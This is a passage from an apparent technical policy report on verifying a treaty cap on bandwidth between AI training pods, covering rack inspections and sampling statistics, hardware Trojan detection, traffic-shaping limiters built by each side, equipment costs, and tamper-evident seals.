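Inspectors can look for such alterations by comparing the server with a reference unit, a machine of the same model that both sides have taken apart and documented. When discussing where to fit network taps, Baker and colleagues name the fastest connections, which are links between chips (terabytes per second) and network cards and switches (around 100 gigabytes per second). Inspectors also have to check much slower parts, because a hidden link of even 1 Gbit/s per pod would greatly weaken the cap.

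| Part | How it could carry data out | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards | They are the normal route to the switches, and a spare card or socket offers a second route | Number and model of cards, and where every socket leads |
| Chip-to-chip links | A cable meant to join chips in one rack could continue into the next | Both ends of every cable are inside the pod |
| Management controller | This small computer on the main board has its own network socket and works even when the server is off | Its cable leads only to the declared management network, which also needs a cap |
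| Expansion slots | They accept extra network cards or a direct cable to another machine | Each slot is empty or holds the same card as the reference |
| Storage and USB ports | Some accept a network or wireless adapter | Number, type and capacity of drives, with nothing else in the ports |
| Wireless parts | A radio chip with an antenna needs no cable | Every chip matches the reference, and no antenna is unexplained |
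| Power supplies and cooling units | They have room for a hidden transmitter, and power cables can carry data | Weight and X-ray image match the reference |

The management controller is easy to underestimate because its socket typically runs at 1 Gbit/s, which is slow by datacenter standards. But a rack of 18 servers has at least 18 of these sockets. If all of them could bring in data at full speed, they would supply 2.25 GB/s and reduce the slowdown in Lucid Computing's example from a factor of about 1,500 to about 5. The slowdown would probably fall by less in practice, because the connection between the controller and the rest of the server isn't built for bulk data. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a similar blind spot in drones, where small secondary controllers typically get little forensic scrutiny even though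 safety depends on them.

Inside the machines, Lucid Computing is mainly concerned about wireless parts. A Wi-Fi module can be the size of a postage stamp and fit in a slot meant for a small drive. Radio sweeps are a separate way to look for one.

If the manufacturer is working with the prover, it could put the same hidden part in every unit, including the reference, and the comparison would not reveal it. Inspectors should choose the reference at random, preferably from machines sold to other customers, and ask the manufacturer to explain every component on the board. They would have to take at least one machine apart completely. Baker and colleagues propose a similar approach for checking the verifier's own monitoring devices, which is to physically scan the devices and take apart a random sample for a more thorough inspection.

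### Why storage has to be on the list

Extra drives inside a pod weaken the memory limit in Lucid Computing's design, even though they don't communicate with anything outside. The design allows only 4 TB of fast storage in the reference pod. If a cheater adds drives and doubles the pod's usable memory from 30.5 to 61 TB, the slowdown falls from about 1,500 to about 350, according to the company's formula.

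Adding about 450 TB of storage, or thirty 15 TB drives, would let a pod hold everything needed to train the 60-trillion-weight model in Lucid Computing's example. The pods could then train together with DiLoCo. Drives are much slower than memory, and the company notes that moving tens of terabytes through them at every training step would stall the chips. The slowdown would be large, but nobody seems to have measured it for this case. The company recommends that operators declare their storage, that the agreement limit it, and that inspectors check it. The parties should also account for storage when setting the bandwidth cap.

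People can also carry data between pods on drives. A technician who moved one 15 TB drive between two pods each day would transfer data at an average of 1.4 Gbit/s. The long delay would make this useless for pods that must exchange results for every token, but it could work well for methods that exchange updates every few hours or days. Network monitors would not detect the transfer. Inspectors therefore need records of which drives enter and leave, and should count the drives again at the next visit.

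Inspectors can't rely on the capacity a drive reports either, because altered firmware could make a large drive report a small capacity. Comparing the drive's memory chips with those in a reference drive would be a better check.

### How many racks to open

Suppose a fraction *q* of the racks contain a hidden link, and an inspector who opens one of these racks finds the link with probability *p*. A single random inspection then succeeds with probability *pq*. If the inspections are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *pq*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one link is

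1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

Lucid Computing's reference training run needs about 440 racks for three months when nothing slows it down. If a cheater has altered 440 racks out of 10,000, then *q* is 4.4 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finding a link, an inspector who never misses one has to open about 67 racks, and an inspector who misses half of them has to open about 135.

To finish this run by the deadline, a cheater would have to alter at least about 440 racks. Each would need a hidden link of nearly 100 Gbit/s, which is fast enough to remove the slowdown altogether. With slower links, the cheater would have to alter more racks, which would make the links easier to find.

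| Altered racks out of 10,000 | Inspections for 95 percent if *p* = 1 | Inspections for 95 percent if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 440 | 67 | 135 |
| 44 | 680 | 1,361 |

These numbers are manageable for large violations. To open 67 racks during a three-month run, inspectors would have to open about five a week. Deterrence might require fewer. Opening two of the 10,000 racks gives an 8.6 percent chance of detection when *p* = 1, which is more than the 5 percent needed if the loss from exposure is twenty times the gain from cheating. That ratio is only illustrative, so a verifier would be unwise to open only two.

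### What breaks the calculation

Warning time reduces *q*. If the operator can restore 90% of the altered racks between the announcement and the visit, only 44 remain altered, and the number of inspections needed rises tenfold. An operator can unplug a cable in seconds, but removing a soldered radio from every server takes much longer, so a short warning most hinders the search for the simplest links. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines inspections at short notice and random times, with inspectors selecting chips by their identifiers.

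A bigger problem is that *p* can mean different things. If inspectors miss half of the links because they are tired or happen to look in the wrong place, opening more racks makes up for the misses, and 135 inspections give a 95 percent chance of detection. But if there is an even chance that the prover has found a hiding place that the inspection method can't reveal at all, the probability of detection never rises above 50 percent, even if the inspectors open all 10,000 racks. In that case, taking a few servers apart completely would help more than opening more racks.

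A few specially built racks would also be hard to find. If ten of 10,000 racks were altered, inspectors would have to open about 2,600 different racks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one were altered, they would have to open 9,500. Ten racks would take about eleven years to complete Lucid Computing's reference run, so missing them doesn't matter much if the aim is to stop very large training runs, but it matters more for smaller ones. Missing a few racks also matters more as hardware improves. If racks became ten times faster, a cheater could complete the reference run with 44 of them instead of 440. For this reason, Shavit notes that the sample must grow as chips become more powerful.

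Inspecting only a sample of racks would also miss tampering with the equipment that racks share. A switch or router with a secret extra connection could serve hundreds of pods whose own hardware matched the reference. Inspectors should therefore examine every shared device, which is practical because there are far fewer of these than servers.

Finally, the sample has to be random. Inspectors who check only one convenient hall will learn little about the others. If the prover can predict which racks will be inspected, it can keep the altered ones elsewhere. If the verifier alone chooses the racks, the prover may suspect that inspectors are targeting those with the most valuable secrets. The standard cryptographic solution is for each side to commit to a secret random number before either reveals its own. The two numbers together then determine which racks to open.

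### Looking inside boards and chips

Inspectors can find an extra card with photographs and a set of scales. They can find a part hidden beneath another chip or between the layers of a circuit board with the kind of X-ray machine that electronics factories use to check solder joints. The chips themselves are much harder to examine. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that X-ray and infrared methods leave a chip intact, but so far they either lack the necessary resolution or require a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. The practical alternative, delayering, normally destroys the chip, because technicians grind and etch it away to photograph the exposed circuitry with an electron microscope.

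This method can reveal a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tested it on four manufactured chips for which they had the original design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so they changed the design files and searched for the mismatches. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, their software found 37 of 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had smaller features than the other three chips (90, 65 and 40 nanometres). The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks of circuitry that perform logical operations.

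Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a better way of comparing the tiny vertical connections in each cell. They detected all of the original changes and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips. But the original test had mostly not used the changes that a clever attacker would choose. In every chip's cell library, they found pairs of cells with different functions that looked the same, or nearly so, in the images. In many pairs, one cell output a 1 where the other output a 0. They used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor, that gives an attacker extra privileges and would be invisible in images like these. More sensitive microscopy might distinguish some of the pairs, but it would cost more.

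Scaling this up to AI chips would be difficult. Their features are much smaller than 28 nanometres, and they have vastly more cells. At the false-alarm rate in the first study, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms. Delayering is also slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding it up by grinding many copies of the chip down to different layers and scanning them all at once. At their figure of $30,000 per chip, using 100 copies to get one complete set of images would destroy about $3 million worth of chips. This method could also miss changes made to only some of the chips. If someone had altered one chip in twenty, inspectors would find the change only if they ground an altered chip down to the right layer.

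Both microscope studies assume that the designer is honest and that any tampering happens after the design is finished. In a treaty between rivals, the designer may be on the prover's side, so a perfect match with the design would prove little. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors evaluate the designs of chips with built-in verification features, then confirm that a few randomly selected finished chips match them. This helps, but finding a deliberate flaw in the design of a modern AI chip is a huge task.

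Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey the defences from design through manufacturing and conclude that no single technique provides enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* also proposes tiers. Most devices would get a quick automated check of their power use, a small fraction a closer inspection, and only a few a full forensic examination.

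Cankaya goes further and treats every chip that a party did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. Inspectors in that design confirm that devices are in place and correctly wired, but don't try to determine what the chips do. This seems the better approach for a bandwidth cap, because a Trojan needs a cable, a fibre, an antenna or some other physical means to send data out of a server, and cables are much easier to find than altered cells. Some antennas for very high radio frequencies fit inside a chip's package, so the approach still depends on blocking or detecting radio. Delayering would make most sense for the limiter and a few other devices that could misreport traffic on the permitted cable.

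### What nuclear inspections suggest

Baker reviews how three kinds of nuclear agreement worked in practice. For each kind, the strongest widely implemented system has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems did worse. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

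This is encouraging, though the record would not include violations that nobody discovered. Iraq's case also shows the risk of inspecting only what the prover has declared. Datacenter inspectors would make a similar mistake if they checked every cable on the map but never lifted a floor panel.

The START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, are a closer parallel to sampling racks. Each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other side visited to check. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At that rate, datacenter inspectors would make four or five visits during a three-month training run and need to open about 15 racks per visit to reach 67. That looks feasible for one site, but a country with dozens of large datacenters would need to allow many more inspections.

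The analogy has limits. Baker notes that START inspections mostly involved simple measurements. Inspectors could count missiles without taking them apart, while a hidden link may be visible only inside a server. Unlike nuclear material, an unused network socket also gives off no radiation for instruments to detect. Baker estimates that direct inspection costs for AI could be similar to or lower than those that states accept for nuclear non-proliferation. But this estimate covers checks on verification features built into chips, and searching whole buildings for hidden cables could cost more.

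### What the inspectors might learn

The prover has good reason to worry about these visits. A skilled engineer walking through a hall could learn how many chips the company has, how it cools them, and what custom hardware it has developed. Someone who can open a server could also plant a device in it. Baker points out that states accepted comparable risks in the nuclear case, where the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their weapon bases. But a private company may be less willing than a government to accept such risks for the sake of a treaty.

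Some remedies come from nuclear inspections, where, as Baker and colleagues note, representatives of the inspected side accompany the inspectors at all times. In a datacenter, the prover's technicians could open the servers and handle the parts while the inspectors watched. Any cameras and scanners could stay in the building, so that the inspectors took away only a list of matches and mismatches. Cankaya wants mixed inspection teams, and as much automation as possible so that fewer people have to enter.

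A neutral organisation could also carry out the inspections, as Ilhan and colleagues recommend for checking chip production. Baker and colleagues agree that provers might trust a third party more easily, but warn that it could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state.

Model weights and customer data are easier to protect than the hardware's design. Ordinary working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the operator can encrypt the drives. Inspectors looking for hidden links need to know the number and capacity of the drives, but they don't need to read them.

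Clearing a rack takes time, however, because the operator has to move users to other machines, finish or save the current work, and shut the servers down. A dishonest operator could use that time to remove a hidden link. To guard against this, the inspectors could name the rack only after they arrive and watch it while the operator clears it remotely. Nobody would touch the hardware until the power was off. START similarly required the host to stop moving weapons out of a site soon after the inspectors named it.

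## Altering the hardware and fitting a limiter both sides can trust

Once the inspectors know what hardware is in the building, the operator has to alter it. A hall built for training has a fast network joining all its racks, and the cap makes most of that network useless. The parties could enforce the cap in monitoring software, the servers' network cards, a device at the edge of each pod, or the AI chips themselves. Where they enforce it determines who controls the cap and which paths out of a pod it covers.

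### Software, empty slots and programmable network cards

Monitoring software costs the least because it requires no changes to the hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's program sampled the traffic counters on each node every 15 seconds. It raised an alarm when a reading exceeded 1 MB/s or the total passed 2 GB in an hour. A cheater could fit short bursts between readings, but averaging more than about 0.56 MB/s over an hour would still set off the alarm.

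The bigger weakness is still the prover's control of the machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest having a security chip or a protected part of the processor sign the readings. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's maker, and a signed reading still wouldn't cover a cable the program doesn't monitor. They intend the software to build confidence within a single country, and it seems reasonable for that.

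Removing hardware is much harder to fake, because an inspector can see that a slot is empty. Nvidia's *Node Configurations* lists 18 compute trays in a GB300 NVL72 rack. Each tray has four GPUs, four network cards for the training network, and one BlueField-3 card for management, storage and customer traffic. The guide also lists a switch transceiver (a plug that converts between electrical signals and light) for each training card, carrying two 400 Gbit/s links. If every card runs at the full 800 Gbit/s, the rack can exchange 57.6 Tbit/s with other racks, which is 57,600 times Lucid Computing's proposed cap. A model that fits in the rack can serve users without the training network, so the operator could take the 72 cards out, or unplug their cables and block the sockets.

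Fitting a limiter to every link instead would be a huge job. Arista (2026), a maker of network switches, counts 257,904 links in the training network of a hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster. Disconnecting that network and dividing the GPUs into racks of 72 leaves about 1,400 uplinks. Disconnecting the network also removes a regular excuse for technicians to work on the cables, since Arista expects about five transceivers a day to fail in a network of that size.

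The storage network needs the same treatment, because one pod could write data to a shared drive and another could read it. Cankaya cites figures of about 3 GB/s on average and 40 GB/s at peak for the storage system of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Even the average is 24 times a cap of 1 Gbit/s. Shared storage would have to be removed or placed outside the limiter, like everything else the pod can reach.

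That leaves one BlueField card per tray. The card is a data processing unit, or DPU, which has its own processor and runs its own software, separately from the server. It can also cap traffic. In one mode, Nvidia tells users to change certain traffic settings only from the card's processor, because changing them from the server as well gives unpredictable results. A verifier who controlled the card could therefore, in principle, enforce the limit even if the server's owner tried to change it.

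Amodo Design, an engineering firm, prototyped bandwidth limiting with DPUs on individual trays in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who were working on their own prototype at the same time, treat Amodo's success as further evidence that interconnect limits are viable. It is good evidence that a DPU can hold a tray to a set rate, but weaker evidence about whether it would still do so in a server owned by a hostile operator.

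A separate limit on each tray is also an awkward way to apply the rule, because a busy tray can't use the bandwidth an idle one leaves over. If the parties divide 1 Gbit/s evenly among 18 trays, each gets about 56 Mbit/s. But the cards are already in the racks, and a tray would stay under its limit even if someone moved its cable to another socket, so the cards are useful as a second layer behind a limiter for the whole pod.

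### How a traffic shaper holds the cap

The rack's 18 remaining cards could connect to a small switch inside the rack. A single cable would then run from the switch to the rest of the building through a traffic shaper, a limiter that delays data arriving too fast.

Many shapers use a token bucket. The tokens are permissions to send data and have nothing to do with a language model's tokens, so "credit" is a clearer word here. Credit flows into the bucket at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Every byte the pod sends uses one byte of credit, and when the credit runs out, data has to wait.

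Suppose the uplink's socket can carry 10 Gbit/s, or 1,250 MB/s. The shaper adds credit at 125 MB/s, Lucid Computing's cap, to a bucket that holds 1,000 MB.

| Time | What the pod does | Data sent | Credit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 0 | 1,000 MB |
| 0 to 0.8 seconds | Sends as fast as the socket allows | 1,000 MB | 100 MB |
| 0.8 to 4.8 seconds | Sends at 125 MB/s | 500 MB | 100 MB |
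| 4.8 to 8.8 seconds | Nothing | 0 | 600 MB |

If the pod had continued at full speed after 0.8 seconds, its credit would have run out in less than a tenth of a second, and the shaper would have slowed it to 125 MB/s.

With a refill rate *r* and a bucket of size *B*, the most the pod can send in any period of *T* seconds is

*B* + *r* · *T*

In this example, that comes to 8,500 MB in a minute, about 13 percent more than the 7,500 MB that a cap of 125 MB/s averaged over a minute would allow. To stay within the cap in every minute, the parties could reduce the refill rate to about 108 MB/s or use a smaller bucket. Over a day, the full bucket adds only 1 GB to an allowance of 10,800 GB, so a cheater gains almost nothing from it in a long training run.

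The limiter circuit can be very simple. CESNET, which runs the Czech research network, documents one in *Rate Limiter*. It forwards data unchanged and slows the flow when it reaches the rate stored in its settings. The user can set different rates for a series of time intervals, and the circuit repeats the series. This is convenient for testing networks but dangerous in a treaty, because someone who could change the settings could schedule an hour at full speed every night. A treaty limiter should have a rate that is fixed in the circuit or changeable only with a physical switch that inspectors can see.

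The shaper should count every byte on the cable, including addresses and padding, or a cheating prover could send extra data in the parts the shaper doesn't count. It should also block all traffic when it fails. Some commercial in-line devices have a bypass that connects the two ends of the cable directly if the power goes off. If the shaper had one, the prover could remove the cap by unplugging it.

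### In the chip or on the cable

A shaper limits only traffic on the cable that runs through it. A limit built into the AI chips would apply to data leaving them by any route, including a hidden one. This was the idea behind Kulp and colleagues' Fixed Set.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a more ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Each AI chip has a secure processor that controls it through an interlock, the links between chips are encrypted, and the design includes a procedure for updating the rules. The project aims for an open design that outsiders can audit and that can withstand tampering by a state.

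Encryption would help most against hidden links. If a chip accepts fast traffic only from chips with the right keys, a secret cable between two pods is of little use unless the cheater also breaks into the chips. The limit would have to cover each chip's connection to the server's ordinary processor too, since that processor could pass data on to another pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that the same security hardware could also report how much computation a training run used, or let auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights.

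The main objection to on-chip security features is the time they would take. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments could remove fast connections, or add limiters as strict as 100 Kb/s, with about a year's preparation. General-purpose security features on the chips might be ready after two years. Even then, manufacturers would have to build and sell the new chips, and the old ones would still work. Cankaya cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the world had computing power equal to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the total would reach about 100 million by 2027. Growth that fast weakens the objection, because chips with the new features could soon outnumber those without. But Lucid Computing's reference run needs only about 32,000 newer GPUs, so a cheater could do a lot with a small part of the old stock.

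Devices on cables face development delays of their own. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a status report by Amodo on verifying AI work by repeating the computation. Amodo reported good progress on the algorithms, but graded physical security and assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track". A limiter needs both, so a year looks feasible for the hardware but optimistic for a whole system that rivals would rely on.

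The two approaches also differ in whose chips each side has to trust. Under the original export-control proposal, the chip's designer and the verifier were on the same side, and the buyer could refuse the product. Under a treaty between rivals, China might have to verify an American datacenter by trusting American chips to restrain American companies. If the United States inspected a Chinese datacenter full of American chips, the Chinese operator would have to worry about what else the security processor did. An open design helps with both problems, but someone still has to check that the finished chips match it, and the available inspection methods do that poorly. Cankaya warns that rival states may not accept protections that depend on trusting a chip's vendor.

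On-chip limits would be more valuable if they worked, because they would greatly reduce the need to search for hidden cables. But limiters on cables are the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon, because existing chips can work behind them and each side can build its own limiters. The parties could add on-chip limits later as a second layer. The advantage of cable limiters may shrink, because some FlexHEG designs would retrofit existing hardware or use the network card.

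### A limiter built by the other side

Lucid Computing suggests that each side could make its own limiter and the two could sit one after the other on the same cable. The uplink can then carry data no faster than the slower limiter allows. If the verifier's limiter allows 1 Gbit/s and the prover has rigged its own to allow 100 Gbit/s, the uplink still carries at most 1 Gbit/s.

The verifier needs only its own device to enforce the cap. The prover's device is useful mainly as an independent meter. If the verifier accused the prover of sending too much, the prover could produce its own count. If the two counts disagreed, both sides would know that something was wrong, but not which device was at fault.

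The verifier's limiter should come first, as close to the pod as possible, and then the prover's device. Everything between the pod and the verifier's limiter is on the uncapped side, so a prover that put its own device there could give it a secret second output and send data from the pod at full speed.

This arrangement puts a foreign device on the prover's only connection to the pod. The device might copy the traffic, change it or slow it below the agreed rate. Encryption protects the contents and reveals changes, and the prover can measure the speed. The remaining danger is that the device sends the verifier more than it should.

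To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that records hashes of everything entering or leaving a datacenter. The gateway contains processors from both sides, and neither side has to trust the other's, because each can watch what the other's processors send out.

The observer watches the cable through a passive optical splitter, which has no processor, software or power supply. To make one type, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the observer from sending anything back into the cable.

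In the gateway, the verifier's processor computes the hashes and sends them out by fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy. The prover already has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes and notice anything extra. The hashes then pass through a device belonging to the prover that sends them at fixed times, so the verifier's processor can't signal by varying the delay. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the prover's device hasn't changed the hashes. In Cankaya's broader system, too, the parties need to agree only on the parts that carry and split the light, which are much easier to inspect than a processor.

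A limiter needs much less than this. If every minute it sent the verifier a 64-bit count of the bytes that passed, it could leak only about 11.5 kilobytes a day, even if every bit were part of a secret message. The prover would see every count through a splitter and could compare it with its own. The gateway also rewrites parts of the traffic to remove hidden messages, but a device that only enforces a bandwidth cap doesn't have to.

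Splitters create a problem for a limiter. To check that the verifier's device hasn't altered outgoing data, the prover might want a splitter on each side of it. The splitter nearer the pod would then give the prover a copy of everything the pod sends before the cap applies. A cheater would still have to get that data through a second limiter to reach another pod, but the verifier shouldn't allow an uncapped path out of the first one. The prover could instead check the traffic using encryption, or keep the equipment that receives the copy inside the area the verifier has inspected.

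### Reprogrammable chips and random teardowns

Each side also has to worry that someone has sabotaged its own device, because even a domestically built device may contain foreign chips. Cankaya and colleagues recommend field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory doesn't know what circuit the buyer will load or where on the chip it will go, so it is hard to sabotage that circuit effectively. A saboteur could still target the parts that every buyer uses, such as the circuits that load the design.

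FPGAs already do similar work where the stakes are high. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to record trading traffic. A German company makes an FPGA network card approved for German, EU and NATO information classified as secret. A secure facility sets up the card's circuits after the chip leaves the factory. These examples show that the technology is reliable and security agencies will accept it, but in each case one authority decides which device to trust. Nobody seems to have used such a device between rival states.

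An open design makes the other side's limiter easier to check. Both sides would know which components should be on the board and which circuit should be on the FPGA, so they could compare a device with the published design. They can't fully check a device without destroying it, so they would take a random sample apart and install the rest.

For example, a hall of 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 needs 1,389 limiters from the verifier, one per rack. Suppose the verifier delivers 1,500 and the prover picks 111 at random to take apart. If the verifier has altered 75 of the 1,500, the prover has about a 99.7 percent chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only one, the chance is 7.4 percent. The verifier could examine the prover's devices in the same way. These figures assume that whoever opens an altered device will recognise the alteration.

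Random selection also doesn't prevent someone from swapping the device afterwards. Cankaya suggests keeping the equipment under surveillance from its origin until installation. Once it is in the rack, it needs a case that shows whether someone has opened it.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months, with salaries costing more than parts. They acknowledge the design still needs testing and a serious attempt by security specialists to defeat it. A limiter should be quicker to build because it doesn't compute hashes or rewrite traffic.

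### What the equipment costs

Published cost estimates are mostly for network taps. Cankaya calculates that taps at the building's edge would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of a datacenter with 200,000 GPUs, which is about $9.3 billion. To be cautious, Cankaya assumes that traffic entering and leaving the building is 100 times what serving language models should require. Handling that traffic would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total.

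This figure doesn't carry over directly to limiters, because the cost of taps at the edge depends on the building's total traffic, while the cost of limiters depends on the number of pods. At the same prices, a limiter with one FPGA and two transceivers costs $5,900 in parts, so two in series cost $11,800 per pod. That is about 0.1 percent of the price of a pod of 256 GPUs, which Cankaya puts at about $12 million. Limiters for all 781 pods in the facility would cost about $9.2 million, ten times the estimate for taps. The limiter estimate is probably too high, because it assumes parts built for 400 Gbit/s on an uplink that carries 1 Gbit/s.

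Cankaya's estimate for the optical part of the network between the AI chips is higher, at roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the facility's cost. The low end covers splitters on all 256 fibres leaving a pod and an optical switch that randomly picks one fibre at a time. An FPGA then records about 0.01 percent of the traffic. The cost rises if the operator has to replace transceivers that don't work well with splitters.

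That estimate doesn't apply to limiters. A verifier can learn something by tapping a random sample of fibres, but a limiter on one fibre in 256 would leave the other 255 uncapped. Under the bandwidth cap, the operator would disconnect those fibres instead. The estimate matters only if the agreement also requires the verifier to see what chips are doing inside a larger cluster.

Manufacturers should be able to make enough limiters for every pod in the world. If the world's stock reaches the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips and each pod holds 256 of them, there will be about 390,000 pods, which would need about 780,000 limiters at two per pod. Cankaya guesses that manufacturers produce FPGAs of this class in the low millions each year. Optical switches for sampling are much scarcer, with about 10,000 made in 2023, so limiters could be installed in most datacenters sooner than taps on the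 internal network.

All these figures cover only parts, not installation, inspections, physical security, or the training that the operator can no longer do. Breakdowns could also cost more than the equipment. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs could earn about $100,000 a day, so a failed limiter that blocks all traffic would cost more than $4,000 an hour. Two limiters in series would fail about twice as often as one. A spare path would help, but the parties would have to ensure that the main path and the spare never both carry a full allowance at the same time.

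### Fibre, copper and the edge of the pod

Passive splitters work only on optical fibre. Every link is designed to lose no more than a certain amount of light, and a splitter uses up part of that allowance. Cankaya finds that single-mode fibre, which datacenters use for longer distances, can usually lose a tenth of its light to a splitter and still work. Multimode fibre, a cheaper kind for short distances, can lose about a twentieth, and only if the cable runs between two machines without passing through patch panels. Measurements from Meta's datacenters show that some links already have little light to spare, so fitting splitters throughout a facility would cause more failures.

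This is a serious obstacle for taps on the internal network but a minor one for limiters. The pod's uplink is slow, and the operator has to install it anyway, so the parties can choose single-mode fibre and strong transceivers. A limiter also retransmits the signal at full strength.

Copper is harder to tap. Datacenters use it for fast connections of up to about three to five metres, including those between the chips in an NVL72 rack. Nobody can split a copper signal passively. At the newest speeds, the signal may arrive with only about one thirty-thousandth of its original power, and the receiver needs heavy processing to recover the data. A tap has to do the same processing before it can copy anything.

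Cankaya considers two ways to copy traffic between a rack's GPUs. The first is to redesign the switch chip that joins the GPUs so that it also sends out a copy of some of the traffic. This wouldn't slow the network, but only the switch's manufacturer could do it. Alternatively, the operator could insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up a weak signal and sends it on. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay at each step, and their makers would have to add an output for the copied data. Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

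A bandwidth cap doesn't restrict traffic inside a pod, so copper links there aren't a problem. Copper becomes a problem when the manufacturer's fast network is larger than the pod the agreement allows. If the limit were 72 GPUs, an operator with one of the planned NVL576 systems would have to divide its copper network into eight parts. A limiter on the links between those parts would face the same problems as a tap. Disconnecting the links would be simpler, but the hardware might then not run properly without the manufacturer's help.

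Google's pods of more than 9,000 chips would also be hard to divide, because splitters don't suit their optical links, which send light in both directions through the same fibre and already lose much of it in switches. The parties would do best to draw the edge of each pod where an ordinary network cable already leaves the rack. For systems without such a point, the agreement would have to allow a larger pod or require the manufacturer to sell a smaller version.

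## Keeping the hardware unchanged between inspections

An inspection shows what a rack contained on the day of the inspection. The operator could plug in an extra cable the next morning and remove it before the inspectors return. IAEA nuclear inspectors have the same problem. They try to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nothing has changed since the last check. If the record breaks, they have to inspect the item again from the beginning.

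### What has to stay fixed

| What must not change | A quick way to change it | How to watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Cables at the edge of each pod | Plug a cable into a blocked socket | Sealed rack doors and cameras in the aisles |
| Server interiors | Add a network card or a drive | A seal or sensor on each case |
| Limiters | Swap the device or run a cable around it | A tamper-evident case, signed byte counts and a camera |
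| The router each pod connects to | Move a plug on a patch panel | A locked, sealed panel and a comparison of byte counts |

The last row applies to Lucid Computing's design, in which a cheater who could choose the assignment of pods to routers would train much faster. Auditors reshuffle the pods regularly, so the assignment has to stay fixed only until the next reshuffle. The limiters make this easy to check. Over any hour, the amount of data passing between a router and its pods should match the total counted by those pods' limiters. If someone moves a pod to a different router, the totals will usually not match for either router.

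These methods only have to reveal a technician's tampering afterward, not prevent it, because a hidden link is useful only if it works for weeks or months. An inspector who finds a mark two weeks later has found it soon enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly recommends tamper-evident enclosures when inspectors can reach the chips and nobody has to prevent misuse immediately.

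### Seals

A seal shows whether someone has opened a door, but it doesn't keep anyone out. It is usually a loop of wire through the door latch, with a closure that has to break before the door can open. Each seal has a number, but a forger can copy it, so better seals also have a random feature. For decades the IAEA used a metal seal with unique marks inside its cap. Inspectors photographed the marks before attaching the seal and later sent it to a laboratory in Vienna for comparison with the photographs.

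A fibre-optic seal replaces the wire with a bundle of thin fibres. Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random, so light shone into one end comes out of the other in a pattern nobody could choose in advance. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with the pattern they see at the next visit. Electronic versions send pulses of light around a loop of fibre and record the time of any interruption.

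Seals make advance warning much less useful to a cheater. An operator who hears of an inspection can unplug the hidden cables in most of the altered racks, but can't mend the broken seals. Checking a seal is far quicker than clearing and opening a rack. A hall of 100,000 GPUs in 1,389 racks would need about 4,200 seals, one on each front door, rear door and limiter. At two minutes per seal, five teams could check them all in about four working days.

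The main problem is that skilled people can defeat most seals. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, tested more than 200 kinds and found ways to defeat all of them, mostly within minutes and with cheap tools. Expensive electronic seals were often no better than simple ones. Johnston also found that inspectors did much better if they had practised on attacked examples of the seal they were checking. Andrew Appel's 2011 study of seals on New Jersey's voting machines concluded that the state's procedures for using them had been ineffective.

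The IAEA's record is harder to interpret because a successful secret attack on its equipment would probably not appear in the public record. The best-known cases involve states that removed the equipment openly, as North Korea did in 2002 when it cut the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site. The seals couldn't prevent this, but everyone knew it had happened. Where the stakes are high, the IAEA combines two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a camera, so that one trick can't defeat both.

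Even a weak seal can help if the cheater has to defeat hundreds of them. Suppose a cheater has to open 440 racks, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of leaving a visible mark. The chance of at least one mark is 1 − 0.99⁴⁴⁰, or about 99 percent, and an inspector who checks every seal carefully would find it. As with repeated inspections, though, having many seals doesn't help if the cheater has found a method that never leaves a mark.

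### Cameras and locked cable runs

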